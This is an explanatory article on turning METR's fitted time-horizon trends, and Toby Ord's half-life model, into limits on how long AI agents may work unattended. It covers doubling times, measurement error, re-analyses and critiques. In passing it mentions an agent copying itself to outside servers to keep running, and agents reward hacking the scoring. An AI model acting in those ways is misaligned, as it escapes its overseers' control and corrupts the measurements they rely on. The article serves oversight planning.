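# Using fitted capability trends to set limits on autonomous AI systems

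## How a fitted trend becomes a limit on unattended operation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, read files and work through many steps without a new instruction for each one. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do unattended, with nobody reviewing each step or standing by to intervene. That limit has to last for a while, but agents improve every few months. Evaluators and AI companies therefore use a fitted trend, a curve drawn through past measurements of what AI systems can do, and extend it beyond the last measurement to judge how long a limit that looks safe today will remain safe.

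The best-known measure for this purpose is the time horizon, which the non-profit evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR times human experts on a suite of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of the agent's success against those times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should fail about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

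From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Because growth has been roughly exponential, the logarithm of the horizon falls near a straight line when plotted against release date. That line is easy to extend, which makes the measure attractive for planning.

### Why a 12-hour horizon does not mean 12 safe hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of how difficult a task is, not of how long an agent can act by itself. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't justify leaving an agent alone for 12 hours. It refers to tasks that take a human expert about 12 hours, and an agent typically finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. At three times human speed, an agent can attempt three separate tasks of 12 expert-hours each in a 12-hour run. If it has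 a 50% chance of success on each and the outcomes are independent, it completes all three correctly one time in eight.

Test tasks are also tidier than most real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Some eight months earlier, METR had put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean every task shorter than X can be delegated, because some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more.

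The bigger limitation is that a time horizon measures success rather than safety. It is based on which tasks pass a scoring check, so it doesn't show what a failed attempt leaves behind, such as a half-written file or a deleted database, or what the agent did outside its task before passing. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) separates the length of an agent's run from how often the person in charge checks on it, and points out that unchecked errors compound as the run gets longer. The developer has to choose how often those checks happen, and can use a measured horizon as only one input.

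### Three uses of a trend

To turn a trend into a limit, someone has to set a capability threshold, which is a level or rate of capability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards or restricts use. Sensible rules take effect before measured capability reaches the threshold. The remaining distance is the safety margin, which has to cover both measurement error and any progress before the next test.

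The most developed use of a trend is to rule out a dangerous capability for a fixed period. An evaluator picks a horizon below which a dangerous act looks infeasible, such as an agent copying itself to outside servers and keeping itself running there. The evaluator then measures the current agent's horizon and checks that it would stay below that threshold until the next test, even on a fast reading of the trend. METR made a six-month forecast of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The assurance lasts only for the forecast period. Its weak point is the threshold, which no trend can supply, so somebody has to argue separately that an agent below it could not do the harm.

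A developer can instead set the threshold at a rate of progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic has set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own more capable successors.) Such a rule has a practical advantage, because a test can overstate every model by the same factor without changing the measured rate of progress. But it takes several models to establish a rate, so a company may well cross its threshold some time before the trend shows it.

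Converting a measured horizon into a permitted length of unattended work is the most direct use and the hardest to justify. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, finds the task length at which the agent meets it, and lets the agent run for a corresponding time between checks. METR publishes horizons only for 50% and 80% success rates, so a stricter standard needs a model of how the chance of failure builds up over a task, such as the half-life model proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. A doubled horizon also may not justify doubling the permitted time. METR argues that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more human labour.

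Few organisations have used a fitted trend to set an explicit cap on how long an agent may run unattended. Most rules in use instead restrict the release of a model, access to it, or its further development. Others require safeguards. By the time Anthropic reaches its threshold, for example, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In practice, the trend mostly affects unattended operation indirectly, through decisions about which agents people can use and under what controls.

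### The arithmetic

Let $H_0$ be the horizon today, $D$ the doubling time, and $t$ the time from now in the same unit as $D$. If the exponential trend continues unbroken, the horizon at time $t$ is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

Setting $H(t)$ equal to a threshold $T$ and solving for the time gives the wait until the trend reaches it:

$$t^* = D \cdot \log_2(T/H_0)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the threshold, and each doubling takes $D$.

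If an agent has a 2-hour horizon and the threshold is 16 hours, the trend reaches the threshold after three doublings (2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16). The time this takes depends on the doubling time $D$, and published estimates of $D$ differ by a factor of about two. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether organisations will build software they now buy, gives 129 days, or a little over four months, for the period since 2023. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, suggests about 3.5 months since the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The table uses 7, 4 and 3.6 months.

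| Doubling time | Time from 2 to 16 hours | Growth in six months | Horizon after six months, from 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 1.8 times | 3.6 hours |
| 4 months | 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 11 months | 3.2 times | 6.3 hours |

Suppose the developer tests the agent every six months. If the doubling time is 7 months, the developer can run three more tests before the agent reaches the threshold. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the developer can run only one, and the agent reaches the threshold about five weeks before the next test is due.

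A safety margin can put the working limit far below the threshold it protects. Suppose the developer accepts the 4-month doubling time, which implies that the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 between tests, and knows that its estimate of the current horizon could be too low by a factor of two. To be reasonably confident that no agent passes 16 hours between tests, it has to act once the measured horizon reaches 16 / (2.8 × 2), or about 2.8 hours. Raising the threshold would give the developer more room, but in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

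### Level error and slope error

The calculation can go wrong through an error in $H_0$, the system's current capability (a level error), or in $D$, which describes how fast capability is changing (a slope error).

If the true horizon is $k$ times the measured one, the crossing comes earlier by $D \cdot \log_2 k$, however far away the threshold is. If the 2-hour agent really has a 4-hour horizon, one doubling has already happened, and the 21 months become 14 (or the 12 become 8). Errors of that size are ordinary, since METR's error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction. METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in the Time Horizon 1.1 release, partly to narrow these intervals, but the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)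 reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The further away the threshold is, the more an error in the trend's slope shifts the predicted date. If a developer plans on a doubling time of 7 months and the true figure is 4, the threshold will arrive nine months early if it is three doublings away and eighteen months early if it is six. Extrapolation also assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, and cannot predict the breakthroughs or plateaus that would break the trend. The forecast can also be too cautious. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which leaves out the possibility of AI progress feeding on itself through software alone, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the horizon. A 4-month doubling time would become 8 months, and a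 threshold three doublings away would be two years off instead of one.

Whether an error in the slope or in the current level matters more depends on how close the threshold is. foxphilip advises policymakers to watch the slope more than the current point, and METR likewise regards the long-run slope, and the date when the trend reaches a month of human work, as the numbers most worth estimating. That is surely right for a threshold several years off, but it is poor advice for a developer whose threshold is one doubling away. With a measured horizon of 2 hours and a threshold of 4, confusing a 7-month doubling time with a 4-month one shifts the expected crossing date by three months, while if the true horizon is twice the measured one, the agent has already reached the threshold.

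The two errors can be hard to tell apart while events are under way. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The forecast started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours and a trend of slightly under two doublings a year, with some allowance for a faster recent pace. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken at face value, the two estimates give a doubling time of about two months, but the 95% interval on the newer one ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. A developer with a 16-hour threshold that February would have found the same estimate harder to use, because it was compatible with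 an agent more than one and a half doublings below the threshold and with one two doublings above it.

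## METR's curve of task length and what a stable trend assumes

All the doubling times used so far depend on the method METR published in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A forecast extends only the straight line through the horizons of successive models, but some errors in those horizons can change its slope.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

The original suite had 170 tasks, all of which can be scored automatically. HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, supplied 97. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. METR wrote the other 66, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, to measure models as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 too. In one of the shortest tasks, a model has to pick out the shell script from four file names. In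 a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and in an eight-hour task, it has to write graphics-processor code that makes a trading tool 30 times faster.

METR then timed professionals on these tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, except for the RE-Bench tasks, which it set at eight hours each. Its researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks that had no usable human time.

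Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent it then fitted a logistic curve, which gives the probability $p$ of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fitted parameters are $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon. $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve has only these two parameters, its upper and lower ends can't move separately. METR notes the odd result that an agent that gets better at tasks it rarely completes can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

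The last step is an ordinary regression of the log horizon on the model's release date $d$:

$$\log_2 h = a + b \cdot d, \qquad D = 1/b$$

The slope $b$ is the number of doublings per day, and $D$ is the doubling time. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, METR found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Over that period the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a factor of 3,300, or nearly 12 doublings.

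That interval is much narrower than the ones around individual models because the errors in the models' horizons tend to be correlated. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI systems given their length, every model's horizon will be too high by roughly the same factor $k$. This adds $\log_2 k$ to the intercept $a$ but does not change the slope $b$. An error that affects old and new models differently does change the slope.

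The choice of a logistic curve seems to matter less. A reply in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend.

### Testing the trend on other work

METR ran several checks on whether the trend holds for more realistic work. In one, it scored its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But their success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, and METR saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

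METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to open-source software. The trend was again exponential, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR attributes at least part of the gap to the time labels. The benchmark's annotators estimated how long each task would take an engineer who already knew the code, and they underestimated the time most for the easiest tasks. Weak models therefore get horizons that are too short, which makes later growth look too fast.

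METR's smallest check matters most for delegation. METR took five recent issues from one of its own code repositories and gave them to the people who maintain the code, to outside contractors and to three models. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. On one bug, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. A time horizon therefore seems to reflect how long a task would take a skilled newcomer. If those ratios held more widely, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who already knows the code. Five issues are far too few to establish the ratio, but a company that interprets the horizon as its own engineers' hours is likely to grant its agents too much autonomy.

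### The starting year changes the forecast more than sampling error does

In January 2026 METR repeated the fit with its enlarged suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit starts. The table gives confidence intervals in brackets where METR reports them, and its last two columns use the doubling times from the enlarged suite.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth in one year | Time from 2 to 16 hours |
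|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 months |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times | 13 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 9 months |

The agreement between the two suites in the top row is less impressive because their results share some data. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the enlarged suite, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones.

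In the earlier example of a 2-hour horizon and a 16-hour threshold, the fit that starts in 2023 gives a confidence interval of 10.5 to 16 months until the crossing, a spread of about five months. Changing the starting year from 2019 to 2024 moves the crossing by more than ten months. The original paper had the same problem with a more distant target, a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours). The full trend since 2019 gave a date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The 2024–2025 trend put half of the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. METR had little confidence in that faster trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

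A trend fitted over a long window averages across periods in which companies were improving their models in different ways. A short window reflects current practice but relies on a few noisy points, and the newest are the noisiest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, argues that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real, since Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Statistical fit doesn't settle the choice either. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, and they describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

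For a safety limit, underestimating the doubling time is less harmful than overestimating it. A developer who plans on an 89-day doubling time when the true figure is 196 days runs some tests earlier than necessary. With the opposite mistake, an agent can pass the threshold months before anyone checks. This is a good reason to schedule the next test using the shortest doubling time the recent data support, even if the longer one looks statistically stronger.

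### What has to stay the same

Extending the line assumes that whatever drives progress keeps growing at its recent rate. Computing power is the obvious candidate, and the compute-slowdown model described earlier makes the horizon's growth directly proportional to it. METR's 2025 paper also mentions training models specifically to act as agents, and automating AI research. METR expected that if either changed the trend, it would speed it up, and thought limits on computing power could slow it down.

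A stable trend also assumes that the measurements stay comparable, and METR's own change of task suite shows how easily they can shift. The post-2023 doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, although the two fits used mostly the same models. On the enlarged suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowering early points while raising later ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models' estimated horizons depend on these long tasks.

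The kind of task matters as well as its length. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, is easiest for companies to apply where a program can check the answer. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues introduced a new suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A line fitted to checkable tasks may be of little use for predicting when agents will be trustworthy on tasks that call for judgment.

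Scoring and statistical errors can also change the slope of the trend. When revising the suite, METR changed or removed tasks that were confusing, had faulty scoring or were easy to pass by reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. If newer agents are better at finding such loopholes, counting those passes as successes would exaggerate recent growth. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

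A different standard of success can greatly change the slope. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the 50% mark with the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the baseliners, the people METR timed. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Because human success also falls as tasks get longer, a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase the task length at which its success rate drops below the baseliners'. METR is wary of using its baseliners' success rates like this, because its payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early. Measured the same way as the models, the baseliners had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

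Elicitation, which means choosing prompts and tools to get a model's best performance, also has to stay comparable. When METR moved to new testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the original tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the horizon of OpenAI's older GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. Both changes were within the confidence intervals. METR also compared three models on the enlarged suite using both the old and new software and found almost no difference, so the software probably explains little of the change in slope.

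Finally, the line depends on which models METR includes. METR covers public frontier models, but it measures some late and skips others. It plots each model at its release date, though companies use their models internally before then. Rodriguez reports that METR's study of Anthropic included three internal models better than any model the public had seen. A company setting limits for its own unreleased agents therefore can't rely on the public line, which lags behind them. The line could also flatten simply because companies held back finished models for longer.

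### Whether the speed-up since 2024 will last

One popular explanation for the faster doubling times is that companies have rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning. If so, the speed-up is temporary. While reinforcement learning uses a small share of training compute, a company can multiply that share quickly without using much more compute overall. If it starts at 1%, it can grow tenfold twice before it equals the company's original total. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, and the doubling time should drift back towards seven months.

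Even if this is right, a developer does not regain the time lost during the faster growth. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years and then returns to a 7-month doubling time. It doubles almost seven times in those two years instead of about three and a half, so it ends up about 11 times longer than the old trend predicted. From then on, agents stay two years ahead of the old schedule. The slowdown would leave more time between later thresholds, but agents would already have passed the earlier ones.

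The history of reinforcement learning only partly supports the argument. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) looks back at a scenario of very fast progress, in which greatly scaled-up reinforcement learning would perhaps have produced an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. Companies did scale it up, but no very large jump followed. The doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, compared with roughly 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. If large increases in reinforcement learning sped up the trend only moderately, the end of those increases might slow it only moderately. However, these figures come from the original task suite, and the recent trend looks considerably faster on the enlarged one.

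Another reply is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, so a new source of growth may replace the old one. According to Rodriguez, METR's study of Anthropic found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and leave open how much came from AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing, and METR's study concerns one company's internal scores, mainly on tasks that are easy to measure.

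Neither side has shown what the doubling time will be next year. Reinforcement learning may well run into its budget limit, but a developer shouldn't use an expected slowdown as a reason to test less often before the measurements show one.

### Two re-analyses of METR's data

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. METR had itself considered a more flexible curve, and in October 2026 two Berkeley statisticians tested one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the simpler of their two models, the probability $p$ that system $j$ succeeds on a task of human time $t$ is

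$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the system's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. Under METR's assumption, $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls (a monotone spline) and used the same curve for every system. Their fuller model draws on item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The model gives each task its own difficulty, so tasks of the same length needn't be equally hard.

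They found that $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, they predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both models scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

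Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Most thresholds now under discussion are several hours long, where $f$ is close to straight, so their result is fairly reassuring about using doublings in that range, but less so for longer thresholds. The tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer ones will continue the pattern. If $f$ has another flat stretch there, a small improvement in ability could take the horizon far past a threshold.

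The other re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact. It allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and task lengths that METR had estimated. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The source is a pseudonymous forum post with almost entirely AI-written code, so the exact figures need checking, but the pattern is what one would expect if most timing errors affect all models alike.

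For a threshold on the level of capability, a factor of 2.3 is a serious error. It equals $\log_2 2.3$, or 1.2 doublings, which take a little over 4 months at a 3.6-month doubling time and more than 8 months at a 7-month one. Suppose METR measures a 2-hour horizon and the true figure is 4.6 hours. The agent then reaches a 16-hour threshold in 12.6 months instead of 21 at the slower pace, or 6.5 months instead of 10.8 at the faster one.

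A 10% error in the doubling time matters far less here. Over three doublings, it moves the crossing date by 2.1 months at the slower pace and 1.1 months at the faster one. The two errors would have equal effects only for a threshold 12 doublings away, which from a 2-hour horizon is more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of human work. But the 10% covers only errors in the human times. The choice of starting year can change the doubling time by a factor of two.

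ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, a typical engineer would need longer than the recorded times on those tasks, so METR would be understating the horizons of recent models and the true trend would be steeper. METR also counted only successful attempts, and because people often failed the longest tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks are probably underestimates. In a small survey of METR's recordings, people spent 25% to 75% of their time on many 5-to-15-minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are and overstates the horizons of older models. All three biases would make the trend look slower than it is, so someone using it to schedule tests could test too late.

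### Objections to the tasks and the people

Critics have also argued that the suite is too artificial, and the human sample too poor, for the curve to mean much. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. METR acknowledges the gap in performance but replies that performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate, which is what a forecast uses.

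That answer works better for some limits than for others. A suite that overstates what agents can do will trigger early warnings if the limit is meant to keep them below a dangerous level of capability, and the result is some unnecessary caution. But if the limit determines how much work an agent may do alone, the same error lets it do too much.

Witkin also objects to the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional network, had roughly three successful times per task and paid by the hour, so slow workers earned more. METR also offered bonuses for success and speed, and recorded screens and audio to catch cheating. The bonus for the fastest person on a task was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on it. Someone who took twice the average time would earn the same amount in extra wages, so the bonus was a strong incentive only for people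 with a real chance of coming first. METR's human times are therefore plausibly too long, and the comparison between contractors and maintainers also suggests this. If all the times are too long by a similar factor, the horizons are too high but the slope is unaffected.

Contamination is harder to dismiss, because it could affect the slope. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks in the suite. Eleven of those families contain tasks with published solutions, and another ten have public tasks but unpublished solutions. A model may have seen these during training and remembered the answers. If newer models have absorbed more of this material than older ones, part of the measured growth comes from memorization. METR keeps most of its tasks private to reduce the risk, and the five issues from its own repository were free of contamination, but five issues are too few to establish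 a trend.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including ones for scientific questions, computer use and self-driving. It found a similar trend across them as a whole, though the result for any single benchmark was noisy. In a reply on Transformer, which published the original criticism, Witkin argues that this agreement proves little because the benchmarks could all be wrong in the same way. Witkin says many of the other benchmarks rely on guessed human times, have similar problems with realism and are targets that AI companies train for aggressively.

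Witkin is right that these benchmarks are not independent confirmations, and in some fields human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for AI. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and later researchers found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work. Human time predicts success well on METR's software tasks, but a developer whose agents do another kind of work would first have to check that longer tasks are harder for them. Without that relationship, a time horizon has no clear meaning and there is no trend to extrapolate.

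## Toby Ord's half-life model and the permitted length of unattended work

METR publishes no horizons for success rates above 80%, so a developer that requires a higher rate has to calculate the horizon itself. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed a way to do this from the 50% horizon alone.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord's model uses survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute a human would need for the task. This would make sense if a long task were a series of steps and the agent had to get every one right, with little chance of recovering from a mistake. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human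 one day would then have a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

Success then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the human working time for the task. Setting $S(t)$ equal to a required success rate $p$ and solving for the length gives

$$t_p = T_{50} \cdot \log_2(1/p)$$

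For 80% success, $\log_2(1/0.8)$ is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The table gives this fraction for four success rates. It also shows how much later the stricter horizon would reach a given length than the 50% horizon, for two of the doubling times used earlier.

| Required success | Fraction of 50% horizon | Delay, 7-month doubling | Delay, 4-month doubling |
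|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 66 months | 38 months |

When the tolerated failure rate $\varepsilon$ is small, the formula is close to $t = 1.44 \, \varepsilon \, T_{50}$, so the permitted task length is roughly proportional to both the failure rate and the horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and a 1% failure allowance could take on tasks that take a person about 10 minutes. If the agent works three times as fast as a person, it would finish such a task in about three and a half minutes.

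A developer could also use the model to decide how often to check an agent's work. With a constant hazard rate, an agent that has worked for nine hours without failing is as likely to fail in the tenth hour as it was in the first, so the same interval suits the whole run. Suppose an agent with a 12-hour horizon takes on a 10-hour task. Without checks, it succeeds 56% of the time. If someone reviews the work every hour, about 6% of those hours contain a failure, and each failure means redoing one hour of work instead of up to ten. This assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure.

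Ord had reasonable evidence for the half-life model in 2025. METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. From the 59-minute figure, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Its exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well overall as the logistic curve, with one parameter instead of two. The model also explained why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace (every 212 and 213 days), since a lower hazard rate lengthens every horizon by the same factor.

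Ord called the evidence suggestive. He had not run a formal test and did not know whether the pattern held outside METR's tasks. The human results already seemed not to fit it. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would have been far below 20% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

### Four minutes or two and a half seconds

Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. On METR's original suite, its time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, then a record, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). Ord's model predicts 93 minutes at 80%. A developer who relied on that prediction would have given Claude Opus 4.5 much longer tasks than older models, although its measured 80% horizon was hardly longer.

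The mismatch gets worse at stricter standards. One alternative is METR's logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, with slope $\beta$. Another is the Weibull curve, a standard extension of the constant-hazard model:

$$S_{\text{logistic}}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad S_{\text{Weibull}}(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

If $\kappa$ is 1, the Weibull curve is Ord's model. If it is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the hazard rate rises. Each curve has one free parameter once $T_{50}$ is known, so the measured 80% horizon determines it. With $T_{50}$ at 289 minutes:

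$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = 0.585, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\ln 0.322}{\ln(27/289)} = 0.478$$

The 99% task length is then 0.11 minutes on the logistic curve ($289 \times 99^{-1/0.585}$) and 0.04 minutes on the Weibull curve ($289 \times 0.0145^{1/0.478}$).

| Curve | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 25 seconds |
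| Logistic in log time | 27 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 6.7 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Weibull | 27 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

At a 99% success rate, the permitted task length ranges from two and a half seconds to four minutes, a factor of 100. Measurement error matters much less. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which in Ord's model puts the 99% task length between 1.6 and 18 minutes, a factor of 11. Setting the half-life from the measured 80% horizon instead of the 50% one gives a 99% task length of 73 seconds.

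A 99% horizon of two seconds suggests that making tasks shorter is not a practical way to make this agent 99% reliable, since nobody would run an agent on two-second tasks. If an agent fails 2% of even trivial tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, no task is short enough to reach 99%. Broken or unfair test tasks would have the same effect on measured reliability. METR points out that if they held every model's score down to 98%, it would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

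More data could settle some of this, but it would take a lot. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them mislabelled. Its entire enlarged suite has 228 tasks. It has too few of the shortest tasks to distinguish a 98% success rate from a 99.5% one, and those tasks are too trivial to represent real work.

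Some of Opus 4.5's gap comes from METR's curve fitting. Both figures predate the March 2026 correction of a mistake that METR found had lowered 80% horizons generally and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. The logistic curve is also very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%. Doubling Opus 4.5's 80% horizon from 27 minutes to 54 would still leave it well short of the 93 minutes Ord's model predicts.

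### Whether agents become more reliable as they go

Ord soon gave up the constant hazard rate. In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With a declining rate, agents would succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones. Since a cautious limit allows only tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, the revision makes such limits stricter.

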